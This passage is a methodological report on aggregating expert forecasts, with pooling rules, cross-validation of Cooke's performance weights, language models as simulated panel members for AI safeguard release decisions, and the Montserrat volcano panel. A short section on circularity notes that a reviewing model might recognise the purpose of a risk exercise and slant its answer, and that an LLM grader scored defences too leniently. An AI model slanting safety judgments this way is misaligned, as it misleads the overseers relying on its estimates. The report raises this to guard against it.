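| Geometric mean | 8 | 69 | 0.27 | No |
| Equal weights | 9.5 | 57 | 0.32 | No |
| Averaged percentiles | 14 | 32 | 0.35 | No |

The median rule returns C's answers because C is in the middle on all three percentiles. It would do so even if B had said that nearly every attempt would succeed. According to Colson and Cooke, earlier research found that this rule does well when experts are well calibrated and independent, but averages do better when they are not.

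The geometric mean favours values that all the reviewers consider possible, so one reviewer who thinks a value almost impossible can nearly rule it out. The ordinary average of 0.01 and 0.99 is 0.5, but their geometric mean is about 0.1. The rule can also give inconsistent results. Combining the reviewers' whole distributions gives a probability of 0.27 that S exceeds 20, but combining just their three probabilities for that event, and rescaling, gives 0.23. The linear pool gives 0.32 either way. The geometric mean's high 95th percentile comes largely from spreading each reviewer's top 5% of probability evenly up to 100.

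### How averaging percentiles hides disagreement

*Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) describes two hypothetical experts, one with a 90% range from 0 to 1 and the other with a 90% range from 10 to 11. Averaging their percentiles gives a range from 5 to 6, which is as narrow as either expert's range but contains only values that both experts thought very unlikely. A linear pool would keep probability in both ranges, so a reader could see that the experts disagreed.

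The width of an averaged range is the average of the individual widths, however far apart the ranges are. The 90% ranges of A, B and C are 9, 50 and 23 points wide, so the averaged range is about 27 points wide. If B raised all three percentiles by 30 points, the averaged range would move up but stay about 27 points wide, while the linear pool's range would widen from about 55 points to 83.

Averaging percentiles is less cautious than the equal-weight pool at high thresholds, even though it looks like the most cautious rule in the table, where B's high median raises the combined median to 14. The averaged percentiles imply a 4% chance that S exceeds 40, against 14% for the equal-weight pool. If the company had set its threshold at 40, averaging percentiles would have hidden most of the risk that B sees.

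Some statisticians have recommended averaging percentiles because linear pools can be too wide. The best evidence against this comes from *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017), which collected 33 professional studies that used Cooke's method between 2006 and March 2015. Averaged percentiles had a calibration score below 0.05 in 18 of the 33 studies, while the equal-weight linear pool did in only one, where it scored 0.04.

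In *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*, Hemming, Hanea and colleagues found the same pattern in the Great Barrier Reef study. Across the eight groups of experts, the median calibration score was 0.10 with averaged percentiles and 0.36 with an equal-weight linear pool. Averaging percentiles had been the usual practice in IDEA studies with the four-step question, so the team was reporting a fault in its own method. Two questions whose true answer was zero explained only part of the fault.

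Averaging experts' medians can mislead even when the decision-maker wants only a best guess. Cooke and colleagues describe a panel of 48 experts who estimated how many of 11,277 ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of the experts' medians was 533, but the medians of the equal-weight and performance-weight pools were both close to 200.

Across 570 calibration questions, the typical error from averaging experts' medians was 1.46 times that of the equal-weight pool and 1.65 times that of the performance-weight pool. Cooke and colleagues call the second figure a 65% reduction in error, but a fall from 1.65 to 1 is a 39% reduction. Most of the improvement came from pooling the experts' whole distributions. Adding performance weights cut the remaining error by only about 12%, and this was measured on the same questions used to set the weights.

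### Results from 33 expert panels

The 33 panels each had 4 to 21 experts, who answered 7 to 17 seed questions. The panels' clients included the British government, the European Commission and the US Environmental Protection Agency. Of 320 experts, 233 had calibration scores below 0.05, and about a third of all the experts scored below 0.0001. About a fifth of the panels had no expert who scored above 0.05, and two-thirds had at least two.

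Equal-weight pools did well even though most of the experts in them did badly. Individual experts typically give ranges that are too narrow, but they place those ranges in different spots. A linear pool covers all of them, so disagreement between overconfident experts produces a suitably wide range. An equal-weight pool can therefore be well calibrated without anyone on the panel being a good judge of uncertainty, but its range may be too wide to help with a decision.

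Performance weights did better still on the combined score. Global weights beat equal weights in 32 of the 33 studies, and item weights beat them in 31. Global weights typically scored 3.4 times as high as equal weights, and even using only the best expert in each panel typically scored 1.8 times as high.

These comparisons are biased in favour of performance weights, because the analysts scored each pool on the same seed questions they had used to set its weights. Suppose A and C are equally good judges but C was luckier on the ten seed questions. C gets more weight, and the pool then scores well on those ten questions partly because of that luck, which won't carry over to S. Optimising the cutoff on those questions adds to the bias.

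### Testing weights on questions that did not set them

Cross-validation deals with this by splitting the seed questions. With ten questions, the analyst sets two aside, calculates the weights from the other eight, and scores both pools on the two set aside. The analyst repeats this for all 45 possible pairs, averages the combined scores for each rule, and divides the performance-weight average by the equal-weight average. A ratio above 1 favours performance weights.

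If the analyst uses only a few questions to set the weights, the weights vary widely from one split to the next, but if only a few questions remain for the test, the analyst can barely tell the two pools apart. Colson and Cooke settled on using 80% of the questions to set the weights, because the resulting weights are fairly stable and resemble those the full study would use.

On this test, performance weights did better in 26 of the 33 studies. If neither rule were better, a result at least this good would occur about one time in a thousand. But the typical advantage shrank from a factor of 3.4 to about 1.4. When Cooke and colleagues extended the collection to 49 studies, performance weights did better in 42, typically by a factor of 1.6.

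The advantage of performance weights comes entirely from informativeness. In the 49 studies, the average calibration score on the test questions was 0.43 for performance weights and 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5, so neither score is cause for concern. In the 33 studies, performance-weight pools were about twice as informative as equal-weight pools, which at these scores means their 90% ranges were roughly half as wide.

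Performance weights therefore give narrower ranges with slightly worse calibration, which is an improvement by the combined score. It is probably also an improvement for a company that wants a useful estimate of typical losses. It is less clearly one for a release decision that depends on the upper tail, where a range that is slightly too narrow can do more harm than one that is much too wide.

The test is also too coarse to rule out a larger loss of calibration. With only two test questions, a pool whose 90% range misses one of them still gets a calibration score of about 0.19, which would count as acceptable. Averaging over 45 splits reduces the noise, but all the splits reuse the same ten questions.

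### Clemen's challenge and the replies

In *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (2008), Robert Clemen of Duke University first asked how well Cooke's method performs on questions that were not used to set its weights. He removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights from the rest, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights outperformed equal weights in 9 of the 14 studies he tried, and a result at least that good would happen by chance about one time in five. Clemen also doubted whether the method's scores give experts a reason to report honestly on every question.

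Cooke (2008), in *Response to discussants*, checked half of Clemen's figures and confirmed them, but objected to the procedure because removing a question on which an expert did badly raises that expert's weight in the pool used to predict the answer. Colson and Cooke illustrate this with a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert gives heads a probability of 0.8 and the other 0.2. If the weights are proportional to how well each expert's probability fits the tosses, the two get equal weight and the pool gives heads a probability of 0.5. If the analyst removes one tail, the expert who favours heads gets four times the weight of the other, and the pool gives the missing tail a probability of 0.32. If the analyst removes a head instead, the pool gives the missing head that same low probability.

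The objection is sound, but the example is extreme. The record is exactly even, so removing any toss tips the weights the wrong way. If the coin had landed heads seven times and tails three times, the first expert would have almost all the weight whichever toss the analyst removed. The bias therefore matters most when the experts are about equally good, and weighting such experts gains little.

Cooke's own test used 13 studies with at least 16 seed questions each. He split each study's questions in half and used each half to predict the other, which gave 26 runs. Performance weights won 20 of them, and he calculated that the probability of doing so well by chance was about one in 800 (0.1%). That calculation treats the 26 runs as independent, although each study supplied two. Performance weights won both runs in nine studies, lost both in two, and won one and lost one in the other two. Counted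 by study, the results still favour performance weights, but the probability of doing so well by chance rises to about 3%.

Lin and Cheng (2009), in *The reliability of aggregated probability judgments obtained through Cooke's classical model*, returned to removing one question at a time. In an earlier analysis of 28 studies, they had found a significant advantage for performance weights over equal weights, but with 40 studies they found no significant difference. Colson and Cooke reply that the procedure is biased, and that nobody had reported checking Lin and Cheng's software against the standard program, which gives very different results.

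In 2014, Justin Eggstaff, Thomas Mazzuchi and Shahram Sarkani tried every possible split of the questions in 62 studies and found that performance weights had an advantage in 45 of them. Colson and Cooke later corrected minor errors in the team's program and used it for their own tests.

| Who ran the test | Studies | How they split the seed questions | Result for performance weights |
|---|---|---|---|
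| Clemen, a critic | 14 | Removed one at a time | Better in 9 |
| Cooke, who invented the method | 13 | Two halves | Better in 20 of 26 runs |
| Lin and Cheng, outside researchers | 40 | Removed one at a time | No significant difference |
| Eggstaff and colleagues, including a later co-author of Cooke's | 62 | Every possible split | Better in 45 |
| Colson and Cooke | 33 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | Better in 26 |
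| Cooke and colleagues | 49, including the previous 33 | 80% to set weights, 20% to test | Better in 42 |

Cooke and his collaborators report the clearest advantages for performance weights, while outside researchers found little or no advantage. But the outside researchers also used the procedure that is biased against performance weights, so we can't tell from the table whether the difference comes from the researchers or their methods. The underlying data are public, so anyone who distrusts the later results could repeat the analyses. Practitioners of the method also ran most of the original panels, and because they believe in seed questions, they probably write them more carefully than a hurried company would.

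### Stable differences and unstable weights

Critics have also suggested that experts' scores might mostly reflect luck, tiredness or the choice of questions. Cooke and colleagues tested this by scrambling each of the 49 panels 1,000 times. They built artificial experts by taking one real expert's answer to the first question, another's to the second, and so on, until they had used every answer. If differences between experts were only noise, the real panels would look like the scrambled ones. In 20 panels, however, the real experts' average calibration score was higher than in 95% of the scrambled versions, whereas chance would produce two or three such panels.

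This is good evidence that some experts are consistently better than others, at least within one set of seed questions. Cooke and colleagues argue that it also refutes the assumption that equal weights are at least as good as performance weights. That doesn't follow, because even if experts differ in skill, ten questions may measure it so poorly that equal weights still do better. They also estimate that in about a fifth of the panels there may be no real differences between the experts.

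The weights in a single study can be very unstable. In a 2018 study of ice sheets, 20 experts answered 16 seed questions. When Cooke and colleagues calculated weights from every possible set of 13 of those questions, eight experts received some weight at least once. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from 0 to 1. Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that cross-validation supports the method in general but not any particular set of weights.

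Performance weights can outscore equal weights on the original questions and still do worse on questions set aside for testing. In a study that Colson and Cooke label San Diego, performance weights had a combined score of 0.61 on the original questions, against 0.36 for equal weights. On the test questions, performance weights scored less than half as well as equal weights.

The quality of the top experts best predicted whether performance weights would help. In the 49 studies, the typical ratio was 2.1 when the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5 and 1.2 when it was lower. In the earlier 33 studies, the number of experts and the number of seed questions made no clear difference, although no panel had more than 17 seed questions. The invented panel looks suited to performance weights because C's calibration score was 0.83, though some of that may be luck.

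### Small gains on the Great Barrier Reef

Hemming and colleagues, who are outside Cooke's circle, compared equal and performance weights using 58 experts' forecasts of 13 quantities on the reef, such as the extent of coral bleaching. Only 23 of the experts had calibration scores above 0.05. The median combined score across the eight groups was 0.41 with equal weights and 0.50 to 0.60 with optimised performance weights.

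As in the larger collections, performance weighting made the groups' pooled judgments more informative but not better calibrated. The median calibration score was 0.36 for both equal weights and optimised performance weights. Hemming and colleagues used the same questions to set and test the weights, so even this modest gain is probably an overestimate. In some groups, the optimised pool's best estimates were less accurate than those of the median individual.

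The work took considerable effort. The team struggled to find questions whose answers would be known within three to six months, even though scientists monitor the reef closely, and found the standard software slow and hard to use. The team concluded that the benefit depends on the stakes. Studies of invasive species in the Great Lakes had justified the expense by citing the value of the fisheries and the risk of lawsuits.

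Cooke and colleagues reply that organisers spend most of their time writing clear target questions, which they should do under any combination rule. The harder problem, they say, is finding a qualified analyst, because the analyst has to explain the method well enough for the client to explain it to superiors.

### From seed questions to target questions

Even perfect cross-validation would show only that performance on some seed questions predicts performance on others. In *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment*, Bolger and Rowe (2015) questioned whether performance on seed questions justifies giving experts different weights on the target questions. Cooke (2015) objected, in a reply with the same title, that Bolger and Rowe had not used the extensive public data on experts' performance. Bolger and Rowe (2015) answered in *There is Data, and then there is Data* that only experiments could determine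 whether unequal weights are useful.

The public data can't settle this point because organisers rarely learn the answers to their target questions. Colson and Cooke report that organisers learned them in only two of the 45 studies up to 2006 and in none of the 33 later ones. Cooke and Goossens therefore leave it to the client to judge whether someone who was overconfident and inaccurate on the known quantities should have as much influence on the unknown ones as someone who was accurate and informative.

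The answer should depend on how similar the seed questions are to the target question, though most clients would probably say no. If the seeds are percentages from recent safeguard tests, a reviewer's overconfidence about them is likely to extend to S. That overconfidence is much less likely to show how well the reviewer judges a new kind of attack absent from the seed questions.

AI companies could test this more easily than most of Cooke's clients, because an independent team will measure S within 60 days of every release. After a dozen releases, a company that had kept every reviewer's original answers could compare the rules on the target questions themselves. The comparison would cover only released models.

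### When seed questions are worth the cost

An equal-weight linear pool is a sensible default because it requires no seed questions, was rarely badly calibrated in the 33 studies, and keeps minority views visible. It is the better choice when the organisers can't find relevant seed questions or have time for only a handful, or when no reviewer does well on them.

Weights also can't change the decision if every reviewer's probability is on the same side of the limit. The organisers could therefore ask the target question first and use the seed questions only if the reviewers' probabilities fall on both sides. They would have to commit to this plan beforehand, so that nobody could call for weights just because they disliked the equal-weight result.

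Performance weights are more likely to be worth the effort when a wrong decision would have very serious consequences, equal weighting gives a range too wide to guide the decision, and at least two reviewers are clearly well calibrated. A company that releases models regularly needs less effort per release, because it can reuse the panel, the analyst and the methods for finding seed questions, though not the questions themselves.

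Colson and Cooke also suggest that the organisers might use equal weights if performance weights do better than equal weights on the questions used to set them but worse in cross-validation. This is reasonable if the organisers write it into the plan before the elicitation. With ten questions, however, the cross-validation result for one panel is noisy, so a small difference in either direction means little.

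Whichever rule the organisers choose, they should report the equal-weight result and each reviewer's own percentiles. If they used seed questions, they should also publish the performance-weight result, the cross-validation ratio, and how the result changes when they leave out each reviewer or each seed question in turn. Hemming and colleagues recommend showing how many true values fell in each of a reviewer's four intervals, because readers can't tell from a calibration score alone whether the reviewer's ranges were too narrow or their medians too low.

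The invented company's report should therefore give the equal-weight figure of 0.32 beside the official result of 0.13 and explain that nearly all the difference comes from B.

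## Using language models as panel members

Human panels rarely fit a release schedule. *Scalable Delphi* (Lorenz and Fritz, 2026) reports that a three-round Delphi study typically takes three to four months. Suitable people are also scarce. Participants in Jackson and colleagues' workshop thought that meaningful estimates need experts who understand both a threat and how AI works in practice, and that few people do.

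Researchers have therefore tried using language models as panel members. The facilitator sends the model the briefing and questions a human would get, plus a persona, which is a short description of an expert to imitate, such as a malware analyst or a compliance officer. Several personas make a panel, and another copy of the model can summarise their answers between rounds. Lorenz and Fritz used simulated panels to repeat the ransomware study in which nine experts were each asked for 50 estimates. Each panel took about eleven minutes and cost $11 with OpenAI's GPT-5.1 or $76 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1.

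### Three simulated panels

Barrett, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases*, used 50 simulated experts to estimate probabilities for the doubts that could undermine a safety case about cyber misuse. The experts ran on GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, for up to five rounds, stopping early if the standard deviation of their answers fell below 10 percentage points. Murray and colleagues needed thousands of estimates for their nine cyber risk models. They used five personas on Claude Sonnet 4.5 and ran only one round, because a second round had changed little. Lorenz and Fritz also used five personas, but tried several base models and added a second round when they compared the results with human panels.

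| Study | Compared with known answers | Compared only with human opinion | Compared with neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Barrett and colleagues | 100 forecasting questions | Nothing | Eight doubts about a safety case |
| Murray and colleagues | Nothing | One ransomware model | Eight other risk models, which one expert checked for implausible values |
| Lorenz and Fritz | AI agents' scores on three cybersecurity benchmarks | Malware, ransomware and ice-sheet panels | Ice-sheet estimates revised after new evidence |

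### Tests with known answers

Barrett and colleagues took their 100 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus, all about events after GPT-4o-mini's training data ended. The simulated panel was better calibrated than the site's human forecasters, who had more recent information. But its probabilities were less extreme, and a panel can be well calibrated just by giving vague forecasts.

The panel then gave seven of the eight doubts probabilities between 62% and 73%. The doubt that cyber risks may outpace monitoring received 71%, although it is too vague for the clairvoyant to judge. Ten repeat runs gave similar figures, with standard deviations of 4 to 7 points. Barrett and colleagues count this repeatability as an advantage, but a panel that made the same errors every time would be just as repeatable. They also calculated that 95% confidence in a seven-part fragment of the safety case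 requires about 99.3% confidence in each part. A test of 100 questions is far too small to show whether a panel's 99.3% can be trusted.

Lorenz and Fritz ran a more relevant test. They hid one AI agent's score on a benchmark, gave the panel the other agents' scores and descriptions, and asked it to estimate the hidden score. With the two main models, the average error was 4.5 to 6.1 percentage points, compared with 12.3 to 20.0 for guessing the average of the remaining scores. The estimates' correlation with the true scores was 0.91 to 0.98. On one benchmark, much of this correlation came from the easy distinction between fixing software flaws, which agents often manage, and finding them, which they rarely do. Within a single type of task on that benchmark, the correlation was 0.71.

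Memorised results don't explain this accuracy. Two of the benchmarks came out after the main models' training data ended. On the third, Cybench, the models' errors were about three to four times as large when they had to recall the scores without any context. The accuracy did depend on information about which agents were strong. When Lorenz and Fritz removed all names and descriptions, the correlation fell to 0.30 on one benchmark and below zero on the other two.

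A human expert would use the same kind of knowledge, but that knowledge helps less with a new model with few close comparisons. On one benchmark, the largest error came when the hidden agent was better than every agent the panel had seen, as is usually the case when a company releases its most capable model yet.

The test also left out the Delphi process, because each panel answered only once. The panels were much worse at judging their own uncertainty. Their plausible ranges contained the true score in only 39% to 80% of cases, depending on the benchmark. Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, found that ranges meant to contain the truth 99% of the time contained it 65% of the time. They fixed this by widening the ranges according to the models' errors on other questions. A facilitator could do the same, but only with similar questions whose answers are already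 known.

### Agreement with human panels

For the ransomware model, Murray and colleagues' simulated experts gave probability estimates that were, on average, within 6% of the human experts' estimates. Their estimates of quantities, such as the number of attackers, were up to 70% lower. These differences compounded in the model, so the human panel's estimates of the increase in total risk were sometimes more than ten times the simulated panel's, and nobody knows which panel was more accurate.

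In two of the eight models without a human panel, the risk appeared lower with AI than without it. The simulated experts' explanation was that current tools could mislead attackers or slow them down. But Murray and colleagues also found that when the baseline had a long upper tail, the language model often returned a narrower, more symmetrical range, which lowered the average even if the best guess hardly moved. A release rule that depends on the upper tail would be especially vulnerable to this error.

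Agreement with human experts also depends on which experts the model is compared with. In the malware study, the two human groups differed by 16.6 percentage points on average. GPT-5.1's estimates were within 5.0 points of Group A's, and therefore far from Group B's. The choice of base model can matter even more. For the most capable AI in the ransomware study, the human panel's median estimate was 30 criminal groups, up from 10 without AI. The simulated panel's estimate was 27 with GPT-5.1 and 175 with Claude Opus 4.1. The written reasons from both simulated panels included the same obstacles, such as law enforcement and a saturated market, so they didn't explain the difference.

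One disagreement did have a clear cause, which was that the question could be read in two ways. According to the briefing, 30% of ransomware victims pay, and those who do pay an average of $550,000. Human experts started from $550,000, as the organisers intended. Four of the five personas on each model started from $165,000, the average over all victims, which was also a fair reading. The one Claude persona with the intended reading estimated $575,000, saw after the first round that this was far above the panel's average, and cut it to $275,000. Facilitators of human panels watch for this kind of convergence without a new reason.

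When Lorenz and Fritz reworded the question, every persona's first estimate was within 6% of $550,000. Testing draft questions on a simulated panel may be the safest use of the method, because it can expose an ambiguity in minutes and nobody has to trust the panel's estimates.

A facilitator can also add evidence later, because a panel of language models is easy to rerun. Lorenz and Fritz used language models to repeat a 2019 study in which human experts estimated how much melting ice sheets will raise sea levels. They then gave GPT-5.1's panel newer observations, and its median estimates fell by 11% to 28%. The panel clearly responded to the evidence, but the experiment can't show whether it changed its estimates by the right amount. Even before the update, its median for 2050 under high warming was about half the human experts' median.

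### AI forecasters and superforecasters

AI systems now forecast about as well as the best humans on at least one major test. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from superforecasters by July 2026. On questions taken from prediction markets, a system from the company Cassi AI ranked above the superforecasters' median. The trend in the institute's earlier *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* had pointed to parity somewhat later, in November 2026.

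The superforecasters in this comparison last answered in 2024, so the institute has to adjust statistically for differences between the questions. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that improving AI systems are being compared with a fixed human score. Good Judgment has a financial interest because it sells superforecasters' predictions, but the institute itself says that the adjustment becomes less reliable over time. The institute planned a new human round for autumn 2026.

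*AI forecasting in 2026* reports that professional forecasters beat AI systems in four consecutive quarterly Metaculus tournaments up to mid-2025, although the difference was not statistically significant in one of them. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here* reports that the best AI on Metaculus was still well behind the professionals in May 2026.

None of these questions closely resembles one about S, the success rate in the invented company's misuse test. ForecastBench gives forecasters the current market price for its market questions. *The copier line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous analysis, found no forecaster that had reliably beaten that price. No market sets a price for S. The benchmark's other questions come from long public data series, such as economic statistics, but a new model's safeguards have no such history. Jackson and colleagues also note that forecasting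 benchmarks have not yet covered the technical questions most relevant to AI risk.

Expert disagreement is one reason companies convene panels, and language models seem to be less reliable guides to expert opinion when experts disagree. *Silicon Experts* (Gürdal and Torul, 2026) compared 15 models with 45,983 answers from leading economists. The models usually agreed with the economists' consensus but did worse where the economists were divided. Part of that may be unavoidable, since divided opinion is a poor standard for judging any answer wrong.

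### Shared errors and circularity

Personas on the same model are likely to share its errors. In Lorenz and Fritz's ransomware test, different personas on the same model differed by 2.4 percentage points in the first round, while the same persona on different models differed by 4.8. After feedback, these differences were 0.5 and 4.4 points. If the personas' errors have a correlation of 0.9 (an invented figure), averaging five personas reduces the typical error by only 4%, and averaging fifty by 5%.

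Using models from several developers helps. Lorenz and Fritz consider disagreement between base models a better sign of uncertainty than the final spread within a panel. But developers train their models on much of the same text, so agreement between those models is weaker evidence than agreement between people who have done different work.

Training data may also contain the answers to seed questions. This is another reason to prefer questions about future outcomes, which Hald and colleagues call the paradigm. If a question is about unpublished results that already exist, the facilitator has to turn off web search and ask whether the developer trained the model on documents containing those results. The facilitator also needs an assurance that the company running the model will not keep the questions.

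Jackson and colleagues raise the problem of circularity, since the model judging the risk may be closely related to the model under review. It could share the blind spots that let an attack through. A capable model might also recognise the purpose of the exercise and slant its answer. Seed questions would not reveal a slant like this, for the same reason they don't reveal a shareholder's bias.

A facilitator can choose a model from another developer and run the same briefing twice with different company names. If the estimate of S changes, the model is biased, but an unchanged estimate doesn't prove that the model is fair.

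Models can also be too lenient without any such relationship. In *FUSE* (2026), a language model that graded safety tests ranked the results much as three experts did, but scored defences 23.8 points higher than they did. It was most lenient on the most unsafe cases. When a release rule sets a fixed limit, correct ranking does little to offset inflated scores.

Officials may reject a simulated panel even if it is accurate. Jackson and colleagues point out that human experts have an institutional legitimacy that models may lack, and suggest panels that include both. Officials would also have good reason to be suspicious, because a company that can repeat a panel for $11 can rerun it until it likes the result. The company should therefore fix the model version, briefing, personas and number of runs in advance, and keep every answer.

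### A language model as a fourth reviewer

Cooke's scoring formulas work unchanged for a language model because they use only a reviewer's percentiles and the true values. Suppose the invented company tries this as an experiment that doesn't affect its official result. The facilitator gives a model, reviewer D, the same ten unpublished seed questions as A, B and C. Two true values fall below D's 5th percentiles, four between the 5th and 50th, three between the 50th and 95th, and one above the 95th. This gives D a calibration score of 0.31, and we assume an information score of 1.5. D's percentiles for S are 3, 7 and 18, which imply a probability of 0.05 that S exceeds 20.

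With performance weighting, D would get 28% of the weight, and the pooled probability would be 0.11 instead of 0.13. With equal weighting, the pooled probability would be 0.25 instead of 0.32, still above the limit of 0.20.

But suppose the facilitator ran five personas on one language model, got the same answers from each, and counted them as five reviewers. The equal-weight result would fall to 0.15, and the company could release the model because the facilitator had counted one opinion five times. With performance weights, the five copies would together get 66% of the weight. Each base model should therefore count as one reviewer, however many personas the facilitator runs on it.

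An overconfident model could also pass a test of ten seed questions, just as an overconfident person can. A model could answer 50 without tiring, which would be a much better test, but the facilitator would have to find 50 questions whose answers are unpublished.

No published study appears to have scored language models and human experts on the same seed questions. The closest, *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (Zheng and Zhang, 2026), weighted language models by their performance on seed questions but included no humans. It used 20% of the questions in each subject of two public multiple-choice tests to set the weights and the rest to check them. It replaced Cooke's calibration score with the average logarithm of the probability a model gave to the right answer, which heavily penalises confident mistakes.

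On the harder test, a panel of seven models of varying quality answered 87.8% of questions correctly with these weights and 83.8% with equal weights. The best single model got 88.0%, so weighting mostly offset the effect of including weaker models. The weighted panel gave wrong answers with a probability above 70% on 1.8% of questions, compared with 3.3% for the best model. With three strong models, the weights made less difference.

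These results suggest that seed questions can identify weak language models, but multiple-choice answers are little evidence of how well a model estimates percentiles for a quantity like S. The models may also have seen the public questions in training. A company that already runs human panels could collect better evidence at little extra cost by giving a language model the same seed and target questions as each panel. The model's answers would carry no weight in the result until the company had enough scores to compare.

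## How volcano observatories and nuclear regulators have used expert panels

Language models have almost no track record on questions like S, but human panels have decades of practice in other dangerous fields. Advocates often cite that practice as proof that structured judgment works when lives are at stake. Tadini (2022), in *Structured elicitation at Piton de la Fournaise volcano*, calls the method's use on the Caribbean island of Montserrat the classic example of success. Success could mean that the panel's forecasts were accurate, or that officials used its advice to make better decisions. Each claim needs its own evidence, because officials may accept or reject a forecast regardless of its accuracy.

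### The Montserrat panel

In 1976 a volcano on Guadeloupe began to shake and vent steam, and scientists disagreed in public about whether a major eruption would follow. The authorities ordered a three-month evacuation of an area with more than 70,000 people, but no major eruption came. Sparks and Aspinall, in *Volcanic Activity*, put the cost at several hundred million dollars. They nevertheless think the scientists who urged caution understood the uncertainty better than those who correctly expected no major eruption.

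Willy Aspinall, a British risk specialist, and his colleague Gordon Woo later proposed using Cooke's classical model in such a crisis. They soon had an opportunity when the Soufrière Hills volcano on Montserrat, a British territory, became active in July 1995 after about 400 years of quiet. The greatest danger came from pyroclastic flows, fast avalanches of hot gas and ash that kill almost everyone in their path. The volcano takes up a third of the island, so people had few safe places to go.

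*Structured Elicitation of Expert Judgment for Probabilistic Hazard and Risk Assessment* (Aspinall, 2006) describes how the monitoring team began giving probabilities within weeks. The team used an event tree, a diagram that branches wherever the eruption could take more than one course. At one fork, magma could first emerge as a slowly growing dome or in an explosion. Multiplying the probabilities along a branch gives the probability of the whole sequence, such as a dome that grows, collapses and sends flows towards inhabited areas. The team updated the tree in March and August 1996.

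The weights came from a few seed questions that the team had written in a hurry. One was what percentage of deaths worldwide pyroclastic flows had caused, and another was the published cost of a well-known evacuation. More than 70 scientists and technical staff worked at the observatory over the next decade, and nearly all of them took part and let the organisers score them on these questions. By then, many of the team's own forecasts had known outcomes and could serve as better seed questions.

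The usual scoring gave the best performer 48,000 times the weight of the worst. Scoring everyone as if they had answered only a third as many questions cut the ratio to 27, which Aspinall says clients usually find easier to accept. In a British dam study, he and the clients agreed that no expert should have more than 100 times the weight of another. The adjusted weights depend partly on what clients will accept, so these cases don't test Cooke's unadjusted optimised weights.

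The procedure gave local technicians a say. Aspinall thinks an ordinary hierarchy would have ignored them, although some had more direct experience of the eruption than the visiting scientists. He also found that semi-confidential answers made it easier for people to state unwelcome opinions. According to Resources' *The Cooke Method* (2010), he argued in the journal *Nature* that year that forcing experts to agree can do harm, and that decision-makers should instead have a measure of the uncertainty.

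From 1997 the exercise became more formal. The observatory's scientists organised a wider elicitation that summer, and a new Risk Assessment Panel began producing regular assessments in December. A Scientific Advisory Committee replaced the panel in 2003. *Risk assessment case history* (Aspinall and Wadge, 2015) reports that the committee usually met every six months and considered 10 to 30 events that might occur, typically within the following year.

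The committee then turned these probabilities into estimates of deaths. A computer simulated the coming year many times, drawing each uncertain quantity from the elicited distributions and combining the results with census data. Officials received a resident's yearly chance of being killed in each area, and a curve showing the probability of at least one death, at least ten, and so on. The scientists could estimate how much an evacuation would reduce the risk by repeating the simulation with a larger evacuated area. A panel on AI safeguards needs the same comparison of risk with and without a protective measure.

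### How the forecasts compared with events

Aspinall and Wadge tested 110 of these probabilities against what happened. *Some Case Histories of Expert Elicitation* (Aspinall, 2013) gives an example in which the committee estimated the probability that the next significant development within a year would be a return of flowing lava. Its combined answer was 34%, with a range from 6% to 66%.

They used the Brier skill score, which compares a forecast's Brier score with that of a simple baseline forecast:

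skill = 1 − (Brier score of the forecast)/(Brier score of the baseline)

A positive score means the panel did better than the baseline, and a perfect forecast scores 1. The panel did better in 84 of the 110 forecasts (76%). It did better in 61 of the 75 that concerned threats to life, which is 81%, although both publications give 83%. For the other 35, the figure was 66%.

These results are encouraging, but they are weaker evidence than they seem. The 2015 chapter calls the baseline "uninformed" without giving its probabilities. If the baseline was 50% for every event, a forecast only had to be on the right side of 50% to beat it. Someone who gave every scenario a 10% chance would have beaten that baseline whenever the event did not happen, and most dangerous scenarios do not happen in any given year. The number of wins also doesn't show how far off the panel was in the other 26 cases.

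The 110 forecasts were also not independent. When a panel meets every six months and forecasts a year ahead, one quiet period can count as several successes. The people who tested the forecasts had also helped to produce them. Most importantly for a company choosing a method, neither publication compares the panel's forecasts with an equal-weight average or with the view of an ordinary meeting of the same scientists. The record supports the claim that experienced volcanologists with good data can forecast a volcano's activity better than an uninformed guess, but it provides hardly any evidence that Cooke's weights improved their forecasts.

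Aspinall and Wadge add that no event had surprised the scientists or been larger than their scenarios allowed for. But that is more likely to be true when the scenarios are broad.

### How much the panel influenced access zones

*An Evaluation of HMG's Response to the Montserrat Volcanic Emergency* (Clay, Barrow and colleagues, 1999), an independent study for the British government, describes how officials in the first years used a map of many small risk zones that scientists revised as the danger changed. The small zones kept as much of the island open as possible, but they were hard to explain and enforce.

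In May and June 1997, scientists warned that keeping the airport open was dangerous. In the worst case, people there would have had only 90 seconds to escape. The authorities kept it open anyway, and observatory staff went there to watch the volcano. On 25 June a pyroclastic flow killed 19 people inside the exclusion zone. It came within 100 metres of the airport, where everyone escaped. Clay and colleagues note that a small late change at the summit had sent the flow along a longer route, perhaps by luck.

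The authorities then replaced the small zones with three large ones: an exclusion zone, a safe zone in the north and a central buffer between them. On 14 August the wider elicitation led to an assessment of the risks of staying in Salem, a settlement outside the original danger area. The authorities extended the exclusion zone that summer, but the assessment was not the only reason, because the volcano had also just destroyed part of the capital.

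Some decisions depended on things the panel didn't estimate. Britain's chief scientific adviser and the chief medical officer for England and Wales recommended in the strongest terms that everyone leave the central zone because of the health risk from ash. The authorities told residents about the risk and let them decide. Clay and colleagues found that this choice was closely linked to the slow provision of housing in the north.

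In later years the observatory recommended changes to a Hazard Level, which determined access to each zone, while the committee assessed longer-term risk. Aspinall and Wadge acknowledge that few, if any, decisions about zone boundaries can be traced to specific advice from the committee, though most were consistent with it. The authorities did not formally explain their reasons to the committee. But Aspinall and Wadge also credit restrictions made in response to risk assessments with preventing injuries or deaths when later flows travelled further.

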